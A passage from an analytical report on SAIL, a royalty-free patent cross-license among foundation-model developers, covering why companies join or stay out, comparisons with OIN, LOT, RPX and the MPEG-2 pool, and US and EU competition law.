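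PACid's suits cost each defendant about $667,000 on average. For a company with no licensing revenue to lose, SAIL's fee is worth paying if joining reduces the yearly risk of a suit that size by at least 3.7 percentage points. The software firm Kaspersky Lab told Parloff that it spent about $2.5 million defeating a suit over computer security patents. For a suit that expensive, a reduction of one percentage point is enough.

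Estimating *p* is difficult because none of the known cases against OpenAI and Anthropic appears to be one that SAIL's license would block. The fee may be small, but it is hard to show that the risk the license removes is larger.

**A lab with few patents** has the most to gain. Anthropic, for example, licenses about eight patent families to the other members and receives a license to about 2,700. Because it has few patents to countersue with, it also needs protection from competitors more than IBM does. Its contribution will grow if it files more patents or buys a company that owns some.

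**A large patent holder** benefits less obviously from joining. Since IBM supplies more than half of the qualifying patents, it was the only original member that licensed out more than it received. On the rough figures above, IBM licensed out 1,630 patent families and received licenses to about 1,080, while Microsoft licensed out 860 and received licenses to about 1,850. Each developer that joins is also one fewer company that a large holder can charge for its patents on models.

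IBM may still gain overall if it never expected to charge the other members. It keeps exclusive control of more than 95% of its portfolio and can demand royalties from OpenAI or Google. It is also protected if another member later sells patents to an assertion entity. Microsoft regards SAIL as one of several tools. Its associate general counsel, Dan Choi, said that AI requires a combination of intellectual property approaches, according to Scherer (2026), in *Microsoft's Choi says AI needs new IP playbook*.

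Canon is a large patent holder that probably gave up little by joining. It makes imaging equipment, and SAIL's license excludes hardware, so most of its patents should remain fully enforceable. Canon has not said publicly why it joined SAIL, but it may have had the same reason as when it signed the Open Invention Network (OIN) license, which OIN says reduces patent risk for companies moving into products that combine hardware and software, including those with AI. Mondaq suggests that Canon could also use other members' models and form partnerships more easily with companies such as IBM. However, Canon would still have to negotiate access to those models separately, as a non-member would.

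**A user such as a bank** gains less than a lab but gives up less. TD Bank Group can use members' patented methods to fine-tune a model and check the results, and it probably does not have to share any patents on its mortgage assistant or fraud detection system. It gains least if it only uses a model through an API, because the developer's license may already cover most of the work.

Banks have reason to worry about patent suits. By 2014 Bank of America and Wells Fargo had joined RPX, because patent assertion entities were targeting companies that did business over the internet. But many of those suits probably concerned ordinary online services, which SAIL's license doesn't cover. A bank that trains or adapts its own models has a stronger reason to join.

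Fujitsu holds patents and also uses other companies' AI technology. In May 2026 it announced collaborations with OpenAI and Anthropic to bring their technology into its services for Japanese companies. It could benefit from a license when it adapts the technology itself, though Fujitsu did not mention SAIL in the announcement.

**A firm that earns licensing revenue** from patents on foundation models has the most to lose. Suppose it collects $2 million a year from SAIL members. Even if a lawsuit would cost it $2.5 million, membership would have to reduce the yearly chance of one by 81 percentage points to pay for itself, which no realistic protection does. Legal 500 likewise says SAIL can suit companies that hold their patents mainly for defense.

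If the firm's revenue comes from chips or user interfaces instead, *R* is close to zero and it could join without giving up much. Whether it earns money from patents within the licensed field therefore matters more than whether it licenses patents at all.

### The companies that have stayed out

IFI CLAIMS' count of AI patent applications in 2025 shows how much remains outside SAIL.

| Company | SAIL member? | US applications | Worldwide applications |
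|---|---|---|---|
| Samsung | No | 682 | 2,162 |
| Google (Alphabet) | No | 671 | 1,672 |
| Microsoft | Yes | 585 | Not reported |
| IBM | Yes | 460 | Not reported |
| Nvidia | No | 401 | Not reported |
| Qualcomm | No | 300 | Not reported |
| OpenAI | No | 27 | 35 |
| Anthropic | Yes | 7 | 8 |
| xAI | No | 0 | 0 |

Microsoft and IBM filed about a third of the American applications in the table. The counts cover all kinds of AI, so many of the patents would fall outside SAIL's license. The counts may also be incomplete, because IFI CLAIMS published its report in July 2026, before many of the 2025 applications would normally have become public.

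Google is probably the most important company that has not joined. In 2025 it filed more patent applications on generative AI (systems that produce text, images and other content) than any other company, in the United States and worldwide. Nvidia filed the most American applications on AI agents, with 128, compared with 112 for Microsoft and 91 for Google. Those may matter less to SAIL, since it is unclear how far the license covers agents.

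None of the five most prominent American companies outside SAIL has publicly explained why it has not joined. Alphabet, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI did not respond to Scherer's requests for comment. Scherer also listed Amazon among the large owners of AI patents outside SAIL but did not report asking it for comment. Some may have declined an invitation, and others may still be deciding.

Darrell West, an AI specialist at the Brookings Institution, suggested to Scherer that leading firms want proprietary tools because their businesses are doing well, and so are less likely to support open source or industry-wide standards. This explanation is a guess about their motives, and it does not fit SAIL very well, because SAIL sets no standard and does not ask members to open their models. Anthropic and Microsoft, which helped found SAIL, also sell proprietary AI products. Google and Amazon accepted a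 patent cross-license for open source software when they signed OIN's updated license, so they evidently do not object to such arrangements in general.

A more plausible version of West's argument is that a company with strong patents on models may want to keep the option of using them against competitors. This could apply to Google, which would have to license a large portfolio to Anthropic and Microsoft. The argument is much less convincing for OpenAI, which has few patents and has promised to use them only defensively.

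OpenAI's patents may also matter little to the license. It had 35 patent filings worldwide by late 2025, according to *Accelerating GenAI patenting activity*, a report by WIPO, the UN agency for intellectual property. (IFI CLAIMS gives the same number for 2025 alone, so the two must count differently.) The filings mostly covered features such as code generation, image generation and text editing, rather than the basic design of models, and some would probably fall outside SAIL's field. OpenAI would then give up little by joining, so its absence is hard to explain by patents alone.

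The same is true of xAI, for which IFI CLAIMS found no patents. Speaking of patents in general, Elon Musk, who controls xAI, has said that they "are for the weak" and compared them to landmines. A company with this view might welcome a license that stops other companies from suing it and costs only $25,000 a year. But xAI belongs to SpaceX, and if SAIL's rules on affiliates extend to parent companies, SpaceX might have to license its patents too.

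Nvidia's most valuable patents may be on chips, which SAIL's license excludes. It could therefore join without licensing those patents, though it would have to license qualifying patents on its software for training and running models. Nvidia has a commercial reason not to sue AI developers, since they buy its chips. If SAIL's members already feel safe from Nvidia, they have less to gain from its joining.

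### Whether membership will snowball

Daniel Castro of the Information Technology & Innovation Foundation thinks SAIL could "snowball" if it gathers momentum. Each new member adds patents that the next one would receive, so at some point most companies would be better off joining than negotiating their own licenses. West expects the leading firms to hold back, although he thinks one shared standard would be good for the American industry.

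Castro is right about the incentive for companies with few patents. A lab that joins after Google would get more for its $25,000 than one that joins today. For a large patent holder, however, a bigger membership also means giving up more. Google would license its patents to eleven companies if it joined now. If it joined after forty more labs, it would also have to license its patents to those labs and give up any royalties it might have collected from them. The snowball effect Castro describes could attract many small members and still miss the companies whose patents matter most.

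The license also has value only if members might otherwise sue. Companies that join SAIL are probably among the least likely to start patent suits over foundation models, since joining means giving up the right to do so. OpenAI has operated for years without a known patent suit from Microsoft or IBM, so it may reasonably think it already gets most of the benefit without joining. The risk that a member will sell its patents to someone more likely to sue is a better reason to join.

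SAIL's growth so far doesn't settle the matter. Two companies joined in almost eight months, and both are large patent holders, the group that should be hardest to attract if this argument is right. But Canon probably has much less to lose at the model layer than Google does. Castro's view would have better support if Google joined, or if many smaller labs did.

### Chinese companies

SAIL has no Chinese members. Biel told Scherer that SAIL had not ruled them out and wanted to be very open, but did not want to admit anyone with "a history of not respecting IP rights". This seems stricter than the published conditions, which let any company apply if it accepts the terms and isn't on a restricted-party list. SAIL may be cautious because it can't expel a member for bad conduct outside the grounds in § 5.8. It is unclear whether the agreement lets SAIL reject an applicant that meets the formal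 conditions.

Castro thought it notable that SAIL wasn't bringing in Chinese companies. He fears lawsuits between American developers, and he thinks these might not hold Chinese companies back. SAIL could therefore remove a disadvantage for American developers, though that disadvantage has hardly appeared yet.

Having Chinese members could be valuable to companies that want to offer models in China. Six of the ten largest owners of generative AI patents in 2025 were Chinese, including Tencent and Baidu, according to WIPO's *Top Generative AI Patent Trends in 2025*. If these companies joined, SAIL's worldwide license would include their Chinese patents. Members would benefit less in the United States unless those owners also had American patents.

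Not all the leading Chinese model developers would bring large patent portfolios. DeepSeek has no patents on its technology anywhere, according to IFI CLAIMS's *AI Patents Break 100,000 Grants Milestone* (2026). Alibaba, which develops the Qwen models, filed four American AI applications in 2025. If it joined, DeepSeek would get a license to thousands of patents and contribute none, though Anthropic's bargain is almost as one-sided. Alibaba has already signed OIN's updated license, so a Chinese developer might well accept an arrangement like SAIL's.

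Yehua Zhang, a technology lawyer who practices in China, wants the Chinese government to set up a domestic scheme, modeled on SAIL, for sharing patents on foundation models. In an analysis that Scherer quotes, Zhang described SAIL as a patent alliance dominated by Western technology companies and said China's AI industry should not respond only defensively. The domestic scheme was one of several measures Zhang recommended.

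Such a scheme would probably face the same imbalance as SAIL. Tencent and Baidu would supply many of the patents, and DeepSeek would gain a great deal without contributing any. Chinese and American developers could also still sue each other unless they joined both schemes. SAIL's license is non-exclusive, so a member could license the same patents to a Chinese group, but American export controls might prevent some companies from belonging to both.

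## How SAIL compares with patent pools and the Open Invention Network

SAIL combines ideas that companies had already tried. Its manager says it is modeled on the Open Invention Network (OIN). Three other arrangements deal with patent risk differently: the LOT Network, whose members sign the *LOT Agreement*; RPX; and the MPEG-2 pool, which collects royalties on video-compression patents.

| Arrangement | What it covers | Who pays | What triggers protection | What happens on exit |
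|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAIL | Foundation models and enabling software | Members, $25,000 a year | Joining | The member loses its license unless it withdraws voluntarily after three paid years; existing members keep their license to its patents |
| OIN | Listed open source packages | Members with revenue above $10 million, up to $24,000 a year | Joining | The member keeps a license for existing products; existing members keep their license to its patents |
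| LOT Network | All products and services | Members with revenue above $25 million, up to $20,000 a year | Transfer of a member's patent to an assertion entity | The member keeps only licenses already in effect; existing members stay protected from its patents |
| RPX | Whatever RPX's acquired patents cover | Subscribers, by revenue, income or risk | RPX's purchase of a patent or rights to it | Depends on the contract |
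| MPEG-2 pool | Products that follow the MPEG-2 standard | Manufacturers, per unit | Taking a license from the pool | Patent owners can't withdraw patents from existing licensees (terms of a sister pool) |

### OIN's list of software

OIN launched in 2005, when companies were beginning to rely on Linux, a free operating system. Its members license their patents to each other for use in the Linux System, the contract's term for a list of software packages. According to Open Invention Network's *OIN 2.0 FAQs*, the list had 5,181 packages in January 2026, including the database PostgreSQL and the encryption library OpenSSL. A technical committee chooses packages from nominations and usually updates the list every 18 to 24 months.

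SAIL's license has no such list and covers building and running foundation models with any software. OIN's list makes it much easier to know what is licensed. An engineer can look up PostgreSQL in seconds, whereas SAIL's members may have to argue about whether a database mainly serves language models. But a new program has no protection until OIN adds it to the list, and OIN's license probably doesn't help a company that writes its own database using the same patented method. That limit would be a serious gap for SAIL, since several of its members develop proprietary models.

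OIN can expand the list by giving its members 60 days' notice. A member that objects can limit its participation by giving 30 days' notice, which freezes the list for that member. From the day the limit takes effect, the member gets no license to other members' new patents, but its own new patents remain subject to the contract for another year.

OIN's contract seems clearer than SAIL's about countersuits. An OIN member that sues another over the Linux System loses its license to OIN's own patents, and apparently to the other members' patents too. If a member is sued over products that perform much the same functions as the Linux System, it may suspend the attacker's license and then countersue without losing its own. SAIL's drafters could use this text as a model, so their agreement may well contain a similar exception.

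OIN also has money to act against outsiders, while SAIL offers nothing comparable. Eight companies, including IBM, Google and Sony, had set up a pool of about $160 million, according to FOSS Force's *Open Invention Network Shifts to Tiered Funding and Expands Linux System*. OIN has bought patents defensively and helped pay for challenges to other patents. Invincible IP, a patent assertion entity, was suing Citrix, Nutanix and other companies over a patent on moving virtual machines securely between computers. A program that OIN founded asked the USPTO to review the patent in November 2021, and the office's judges ruled against every challenged claim in January 2023. OIN puts the program's success rate at about 90%, though it concedes that recent changes at the USPTO have made such reviews less effective.

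### What changed with OIN 2.0

For about 20 years, OIN's members paid nothing. In January 2026 OIN introduced a new contract, OIN 2.0, with annual fees based on revenue. Individuals and organizations with revenue below $10 million still join for free. The fee is $1,000 for revenue up to $50 million, $8,000 up to $100 million, $16,000 up to $500 million and $24,000 above that.

The new contract adds more than 650 packages and any that OIN lists later. Older members can keep their license for the earlier packages for free without signing the new contract. A company that signs and then stops paying loses its license to the other signatories' patents for the newer packages.

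OIN's wider network has more than 4,100 members, but only companies that have signed OIN 2.0 license each other for the newest packages. At the launch, Open Invention Network reported more than 100 commitments, including from Google, Amazon and Alibaba. Open Invention Network (2026) announced that ByteDance, which owns TikTok, joined in August. Even 100 companies would be about nine times SAIL's membership, and they include several large AI developers that SAIL lacks.

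Six of SAIL's eleven members also support OIN 2.0. The other five (Anthropic, Block, eBay, Figma and Genentech) were not among the supporters OIN named in January, but OIN named only about 20.

Belonging to both makes sense because the licenses cover different parts of the same work. Suppose Meta trains a model on thousands of computers that it manages with Kubernetes, an open source program on OIN's list. OIN's license protects Meta from an IBM patent on something Kubernetes does, and SAIL's license protects it from an IBM patent on the training method. SAIL probably wouldn't cover ordinary Kubernetes, because Kubernetes wasn't designed mainly to serve foundation models.

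### Whether OIN could have covered AI

Amanda Brock, chief executive of OpenUK, which promotes open technology, questioned why SAIL's founders needed a new organization when they could have extended OIN and used its existing membership. Brock guessed that they wanted a new team for AI, and expected OIN to become the main patent body for AI in the long run. Brock also thought SAIL's fee would deter companies and keep SAIL mainly American, whereas OIN had grown by being free for over 25 years.

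That figure is too high because OIN was only 21 years old in 2026 and had started charging fees ten weeks before SAIL launched. For a company with revenue above $500 million, SAIL now costs just $1,000 a year more than OIN 2.0.

Brock's criticism is much stronger for small firms. A company with revenue of $20 million pays OIN $1,000 and SAIL up to $25,000. One with revenue of $5 million pays OIN nothing, while SAIL's full fee would be 0.5% of its revenue. SAIL says discounts may be available for early-stage companies, while CMS says they may be available for smaller companies. If eligibility depends on a company's age, a 15-year-old software firm with revenue of $20 million would not qualify. Even a start-up can't rely on a discount, because SAIL doesn't guarantee one.

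SAIL's large members have a selfish reason to let start-ups join for free, because the license would stay with a start-up's patents even if the start-up failed. A permanent license to a struggling company's patents is probably worth more to Microsoft than the $25,000 the company would pay.

The prediction about geography looks weaker because both companies that joined after the launch are Japanese. But neither is small, so their joining provides little evidence about whether the fee deters small firms abroad.

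OIN's contract would have made it fairly easy to extend its license to AI, since OIN can change the list of covered software itself. The extension might also have brought in patents from Google and Amazon. But OIN left AI out of its June 2024 update because it takes a measured approach to new technologies, according to Open Invention Network's *OIN Community Members Gain Access to More Patents* (2024). Managing IP's *‘Wait and see’: Open Invention Network steers clear of AI* reported the same decision. SAIL's founders started work less than a year after that update. OIN now expects future lists to include AI and machine learning software.

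Even then, a list of open source packages would not do what SAIL does. If OIN added a library for training models, companies that use the library would be protected, but Anthropic's private training code would not be. To cover that code, OIN would have needed a second definition much like SAIL's, and members with valuable patents on models could have responded by limiting their participation. A separate agreement avoided that risk, but it started with only nine members. Brock may still be right about small firms that build on open models, since a free OIN license could be enough for them.

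### LOT and the patents that members sell

SAIL is more like the LOT Network than the comments of SAIL's manager suggest. The license in both contracts is "present, fully vested and irrevocable", and anyone who buys a member has six months to join. But LOT members can still sue each other over a patent until its owner transfers it to an assertion entity. Every other member then gets a license to that patent for all its products and services.

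Under the *LOT Agreement*, an assertion entity is generally a company that, with its affiliates, got more than half of its revenue over the past year from asserting patents. Each infringement complaint counts as $100,000 of such revenue, so a new shell company with no other income qualifies as soon as it sues. A company with a plan to earn most of its revenue this way also qualifies. A manufacturer that buys a patent to attack a competitor usually does not. SAIL doesn't need this test because its license applies regardless of who owns the patent.

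LOT is also far larger. LOT Network (2025) reports more than 5,700 members, which own nearly six million patents and applications and about 24% of active American patents. Its members include IBM, Microsoft and Canon, which also belong to SAIL, and Google and Samsung, which do not.

For IBM, Microsoft and Canon, this overlap weakens one of the best reasons to join SAIL. LOT describes IBM as a regular seller of patents, including to assertion entities. If IBM sold one of them a patent on compressing language models, Microsoft would already have a license through LOT, and that license would also cover the chips and applications that SAIL excludes. LOT would protect Microsoft in the same way if Google sold the patent. SAIL adds protection if IBM sues or sells the patent to an ordinary competitor. Suits between large AI developers have been rare so far, so the extra protection may be modest.

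Under LOT's agreement, a new member that sold patents to an assertion entity in the two years before joining must also give back any money it later receives from their use against other members. SAIL's agreement doesn't appear to contain a similar rule, so a company that sold patents shortly before joining could keep a share of the proceeds from suits against its fellow members.

A company that leaves LOT keeps its licenses only to patents that have already reached assertion entities. Its own patents remain subject to the agreement for everyone who was a member when it left. The electronics maker TCL left in October 2025 with more than 70,000 patents and applications. Companies that join LOT now get no protection from those patents, so joining late is a disadvantage, as it is in SAIL. In 2025 assertion entities sued six companies outside LOT over patents that LOT members had once owned.

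### What RPX can buy

RPX can deal with patents that no member has ever owned, which neither SAIL nor LOT can do. It buys patents from inventors, universities, bankrupt companies and assertion entities, sometimes to settle a pending suit. It then licenses them to its subscribers and promises never to assert them itself. In principle, RPX could pay the University of Tennessee Research Foundation for a license to the two patents the foundation is asserting against Anthropic, while SAIL could only invite the foundation to join.

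The approach is expensive. RPX says in *The Best Defense Is a Good Defense* that it has spent more than $5.5 billion on rights to over 330,000 patents and applications. SAIL's yearly income would buy few patents.

RPX often buys rights for its clients without buying the patent itself. According to RPX's *Form 10-K* for 2017, about three-quarters of the $1.1 billion it had spent from its own funds went on such rights. These generally benefit only companies that are clients at the time, so the patent's owner can still sue everyone else, including companies that subscribe later. Buying from assertion entities also rewards them and could encourage more suits. SAIL avoids this problem because it pays nothing to patent owners, but this gives outsiders little reason to cooperate.

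### How the MPEG-2 pool worked

The MPEG-2 pool shows what SAIL would look like if its members wanted royalties. MPEG-2 is a standard for compressing video, used in DVDs and digital television. A television can decode a broadcast only if both follow the same standard, so manufacturers had to use MPEG-2, and doing so infringed patents with many different owners.

In 1993 companies interested in the standard began looking for a way to license these patents together. An independent expert and an assistant went through about 8,000 patent abstracts and 800 American patents to find the ones the standard required. Columbia University and eight companies, including Fujitsu, then agreed to license theirs as a package through an agent called MPEG LA. If the parties later disagreed about whether a patent belonged in the package, they would ask an independent expert, according to the U.S. Department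 of Justice's *Justice Department Approves Proposal for Joint Licensing of Patents* (1997).

SAIL has no comparable search, so a member doesn't know exactly which patents its license covers, and may find out only when someone threatens to sue.

The pool's price also depended on how many products a company sold. Via LA's *MPEG-2* lists a royalty of $2.50 for each consumer product from 2002, so a company that sold a million DVD players in 2005 owed $2.5 million. The royalties on its first 10,000 players would have equaled SAIL's annual fee. The rate has since fallen to 35 cents, and the remaining patents are in force only in Malaysia.

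A pool like this suits patent owners that want to be paid and manufacturers with no patents to trade. MPEG-2's licensees include Canon, the supermarket chain Lidl and a church in Gaithersburg. Under the terms of a sister pool, MPEG-2 Systems, a patent owner can't withdraw its patents from companies that have already signed up. SAIL gives existing members much the same protection when a patent owner leaves.

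### Whether AI will have standard-essential patents

A standard-essential patent is one that a company can't avoid infringing if it follows a technical standard. Once an industry has adopted the standard, the owner could demand far more than the invention was worth when engineers could still choose an alternative. Standards bodies therefore usually ask owners to promise licenses on fair, reasonable and nondiscriminatory (FRAND) terms. The promise allows royalties but limits how much the owner can charge and whom it can refuse.

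Marks & Clerk suggest that patents on foundation models may resemble standard-essential patents even without a standards body, because competitors all use the same basic technology. They think SAIL may be the industry's answer and expect questions about FRAND-like duties to follow. CMS reports that some people see SAIL as the start of a market for standard-essential patents in AI, but notes that no standards body sets rules for how the models work together.

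SAIL sets no technical standard, and its members can build models however they like. Company A's hypothetical patent on scoring training documents qualifies for SAIL's license, but it isn't essential, because a developer can choose documents in many other ways.

Marks & Clerk's argument is stronger for a method that nearly every developer uses, such as attention. If a valid patent covered attention broadly, avoiding it could be as hard as avoiding a patent on MPEG-2. But its owner would have made no FRAND promise, and could charge as much as developers would pay or refuse to license it. Calling the patent standard-essential would wrongly suggest that a FRAND promise protects developers. SAIL doesn't give outsiders that protection either, because its members don't have to license their patents to developers who haven't joined.

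Official AI standards could still produce standard-essential patents, most likely in Europe. The standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are writing standards to accompany the EU's AI Act, and a company that follows one can presume it meets the corresponding legal requirements. CMS notes that both bodies have intellectual property rules that could lead to such patents.

*Exploring Patent Pools as a Regulatory Tool for Managing AI-Related Patents* (Kasap, 2026), a study for the Japan Patent Office, suggests that fewer patents will be essential to meeting AI standards than telecoms standards. Drawing on interviews, it found that companies can meet the new AI standards in several ways. A phone has to send data exactly as the 5G standard prescribes, but a developer required to test a model for bias can usually choose its own test. The new standards deal mainly with safety and quality, and Kasap found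 it unclear how far they cover connections between systems.

Essential patents seem most likely in those connections. Suppose a future standard required AI companies to mark generated images with one hidden signal so that any browser could detect it. A patent on that signal would be essential because no other signal would work. If a SAIL member owned the patent, other members could probably put the signal into their models for free, while outsiders would have to rely on any FRAND promise the owner had made. Browser makers might also need a license, even if they belonged to SAIL, because a browser is an end-user application.

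Kasap expects patents to cause more trouble in products such as automated vehicles and medical devices than in the underlying AI. These products need 5G and video standards, which have many essential patents, and SAIL's license covers little of this technology. Kasap proposes a separate pool of nonessential patents on safety, accuracy and reducing bias, with different packages for small companies. Unlike SAIL, the pool would let a start-up license only the patents it needs.

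## How competition law treats an agreement like SAIL

Through SAIL, competitors such as Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft have agreed to charge each other nothing for patents on foundation models. Competition law covers agreements like this because companies can use patent licenses to fix prices, divide up markets or keep rivals out. It allows most such agreements, since a license usually lets more companies use an invention.

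No competition authority is known to have reviewed or cleared SAIL, and the Shared AI License Foundation mentioned no review at its launch. By contrast, the owners of the MPEG-2 patents asked the US Justice Department in 1997 to review their joint licensing plan. Without a known review, any judgment about SAIL's legality rests on applying general rules to its terms as Mondaq and Legal 500 describe them. An authority with all the facts might decide differently.

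### Why one licensor can be cheaper than two

Economists first ask whether the patents are complements or substitutes. Two patents are complements if a product needs both, and substitutes if either will do. The French mathematician Antoine Augustin Cournot worked out the theory of complements in 1838, using the example of a brass maker that buys copper from one monopolist and zinc from another. *Intellectual Property Pools and Aggregation* recounts that brass then costs more than if one company sold both metals, and the two monopolists earn less. Shapiro applied the same reasoning to patents.

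Suppose 120 developers each need both company A's method of scoring documents and company B's method of saving memory. If the two royalties total *P* thousand dollars a year, 120 − *P* developers pay and the rest do without. If A charges *a* thousand dollars and B charges *b* thousand, A earns *a*(120 − *a* − *b*) thousand, which is highest when *a* = (120 − *b*)/2. B faces the same problem, so each charges $40,000, for a total of $80,000. A joint licensor would maximize *P*(120 − *P*) by charging $60,000 for both.

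| | Total royalty per developer | Developers that pay | Combined income of A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B set royalties separately | $80,000 | 40 | $3.2 million |
| One joint licensor | $60,000 | 60 | $3.6 million |

A and B could get the better result by charging $30,000 each, but neither would keep to that royalty. If A raised its royalty to $45,000, it would lose 15 developers but earn $2.03 million instead of $1.8 million. B's income would fall to $1.35 million, which A has no reason to care about. The problem gets worse with more owners. Eleven owners of essential patents would charge about $10,000 each, or $110,000 in total, and only ten developers would pay.

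If the two methods were substitutes, developers would choose the cheaper one, and competition would push both royalties toward zero. A joint licensor would still charge $60,000. The same agreement can therefore lower the price of complements but raise the price of substitutes.

In *Reverse Patent Pools and Other TTBER Tall Tales*, Auer and Colangelo (2026) give this as the reason antitrust law generally favors patent pools. Their argument concerns standard-essential patents, which are complements by definition. SAIL's license probably covers both complements and substitutes, since two members may well own patents on rival ways of doing the same thing.

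### What a zero royalty changes

A zero royalty removes the usual objection to combining substitute patents, since members can't overcharge each other for patents they license for free. It also adds nothing to the cost of each sale. Competitors that pay each other a royalty on every unit can use it to keep their prices high, and they may have to reveal sales figures to calculate it. SAIL's flat fee doesn't require them to.

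The fee deters some companies. If SAIL's members owned both patents in the example, and the 120 developers had no other reason to join, 95 of them would find the methods worth the $25,000 fee, which is still more than the number that would pay a joint licensor.

Developers that don't join get none of this benefit. A and B can each still charge them $40,000, because SAIL offers outsiders no package. But SAIL doesn't make the complements problem worse for outsiders, and it preserves competition between substitutes because members set their royalties for outsiders independently.

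SAIL's members apply the zero royalty only to their own patents, and SAIL does not bargain with outside owners. It therefore differs from licensing negotiation groups, in which companies bargain jointly with patent owners. Auer and Colangelo report that the US Justice Department has criticized those groups as buyer cartels. A skeptic could still describe the zero royalty as an agreement among buyers to pay nothing, because SAIL's members use patents as well as own them. The comparison would be much closer if members agreed on what to offer an outsider such as the University of Tennessee Research Foundation.

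The more serious objection is that a free license to future patents reduces the reward for inventing. American and European authorities both raise it.

### The American rules

Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements, such as price fixing between competitors, as illegal in themselves. They judge most others under the rule of reason, weighing the harm to competition against the benefits.

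The Supreme Court applied this kind of analysis to patents in *Standard Oil (Indiana) v. United States* (1931). Four companies had patents on different ways of cracking, which uses heat and pressure to get more gasoline from crude oil. They released each other from past claims, cross-licensed their patents and shared the royalties from other refiners. The government conceded that the cross-license was legal but challenged the royalty arrangements. The government lost because the companies did not control the market. They owned or licensed 55% of cracking capacity, but cracked gasoline was only about 26% of all gasoline produced.

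SAIL includes a release and a cross-license, both of which the government accepted in that case. It does not include the shared royalties that the government challenged. The court also mentioned a 1915 agreement in which car makers cross-licensed improvements without royalties, but it did not rule on whether that agreement was lawful. SAIL's supporters can't rely too heavily on the case, because courts became much stricter with patent pools from the 1940s to the 1970s and ordered several to dissolve. Courts have been more lenient since the 1980s.

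The main official guidance is the *Antitrust Guidelines for the Licensing of Intellectual Property*, which the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission issued in 2017. In 2026, the law firm Cadwalader described them as still current. They do not bind courts, but they indicate when the agencies are likely to object.

Broader guidance on collaboration between competitors is missing. The Justice Department and Federal Trade Commission withdrew their 2000 guidelines in December 2024, and the Justice Department noted that the guidelines relied on older documents no longer in effect. In February 2026 the two agencies asked the public what new guidance should contain and named joint licensing as a possible subject. They were still working on the guidance in July, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026), and no replacement is known to have appeared since.

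### The European rules

Article 101(1) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements that restrict competition. Article 101(3) exempts an agreement that improves production or promotes technical progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, contains no unnecessary restrictions and does not eliminate competition in a substantial part of the market. Whoever challenges the agreement must prove that it restricts competition, and the companies must then prove that it meets all four conditions.

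Many patent licenses avoid this analysis through a block exemption, a regulation that treats a class of agreements as lawful. The current version, the European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) 2026/877* (2026), took effect on May 1, 2026, three weeks after SAIL launched, and expires in April 2038. It covers licenses between two companies if they compete and have a combined market share of at most 20%, or if they don't compete and each has a share of at most 30%. SAIL's license has eleven parties, so the exemption does not apply.

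That does not make SAIL illegal. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the application of Article 101 of the Treaty* (2026) explain that agreements outside the exemption need individual assessment, with no presumption against them. The Commission's assessment of SAIL would depend partly on whether it is a technology pool. The regulation describes a pool as licensing its technologies to contributors "or" third parties, while the guidelines say contributors "and" third parties. SAIL licenses only its members, so it fits the regulation's description better than the guidelines'.

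If SAIL is not a pool, the Commission would apply the principles of the block exemption by analogy. SAIL's known terms avoid the most serious restrictions, because they don't fix the price of members' products, limit output, divide customers or stop anyone from doing research. The members' combined share might exceed the exemption's 20% limit, depending on how the Commission defined the market. Even then, the Commission considers an infringement unlikely if at least four independent technologies compete with the licensed one. A's method would probably meet that test because developers can choose training documents in many ways, but a patent that broadly covered attention might not.

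If SAIL is a pool, it could qualify for a safe harbor regardless of its market share, but only if it meets eight conditions. Cooley's *Europe's New Tech-Licensing Rules* (2026) describes this safe harbor as tighter than before.

| Condition | Does SAIL meet it? |
|---|---|
| All interested patent owners can take part in creating the pool | Doubtful, since the founders shaped the original agreement |
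| Licensees can find out which patents are in it | Probably not, since SAIL is not known to publish a list of Licensed Patents |
| It contains only essential patents, chosen by a disclosed method | No |
| It limits exchanges of sensitive information | Unclear, though SAIL needs no sales figures |
| Owners license their patents to it non-exclusively | Yes |
| Anyone can get a license on fair, reasonable and nondiscriminatory terms | Doubtful, since a company must license its own patents in return |
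| Members and licensees can freely challenge the patents | Probably not |
| Members and licensees can develop competing technology | Yes, as far as is known |

SAIL would almost certainly fall outside the safe harbor and need individual assessment. Some of the conditions it fails to meet matter less for SAIL than they would for a pool that charges royalties. For example, the Commission worries that licensees will pay for patents they don't need, but a SAIL member pays the same fee however many patents the license includes.

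Its concern about outside inventors does apply to SAIL. Suppose a start-up outside SAIL patents a slightly better way to save memory and asks $500,000 a year for it. Members already have B's method for free, so they may not buy a license. The start-up can still sell to non-members, and it would have the same problem if B had given its method away without SAIL. But eleven companies sharing their patents at once could close off more of the market than a single owner giving its patents away.

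### Less reason to invent, or to patent

The American guidelines describe a risk in arrangements much like SAIL. If members must license current and future technology to each other at minimal cost, each may do less research because the others can use the results almost for free.

Suppose a member, A, could develop a faster training method for $5 million. The method would save A $4 million, and three other members would each pay $1 million to use it. Without SAIL, A would get $7 million in savings and fees and go ahead. Under SAIL, it would get only the $4 million in savings and drop the project, unless companies outside SAIL would pay more than $1 million in total for licenses.

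A might also develop the method and keep it secret, since competitors can't see how it trains its models. The public would then lose the description that a patent contains. SAIL makes secrecy safer, because A would have a license if another member later patented the same method. Secrecy may be more common than abandoned research, since AI developers probably earn far more from better models than from patent royalties.

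The American agencies expect problems only when an arrangement includes a large share of the potential research in a field. Google, OpenAI and Nvidia all do research outside SAIL, so an American objection is unlikely for now. If they joined, it would be harder to argue that SAIL excludes rivals but easier to argue that it weakens the incentive to invent.

The European Commission is similarly concerned when competitors with significant market power share future improvements, because neither can then get ahead. It is less concerned about agreements that only create "design freedom", meaning that each company can develop its own technology without fear of a lawsuit. There is a good case that SAIL fits that description, because members share no code or trade secrets and can still compete by building better models. The case is weaker where a published patent contains everything a competitor needs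 to copy the method.

### Who can join

SAIL's published terms and broad eligibility help it under both systems. In *Standard Oil*, the Supreme Court said that exchanging patents may promote competition if every manufacturer can take part on reasonable terms. Members' freedom to license outsiders also helps, because a company that doesn't want to join can ask each patent owner for a license separately.

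American law generally does not require a group like SAIL to admit everyone. Under the 2017 guidelines, exclusion is unlikely to harm competition unless the members together have market power and the excluded companies can't compete effectively without the license. Google and OpenAI plainly can compete without it. A small developer might have a better argument if several members sued it and SAIL then refused to admit it, but no such case is known.

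The Commission is stricter with pools. The stronger a pool's market position, the more likely it is to break the law by refusing some licensees. If SAIL rejected a Chinese developer for its record on intellectual property, as its manager has suggested it might, it could defend the decision more easily with a written standard that it had applied to everyone.

### Members that challenge a patent

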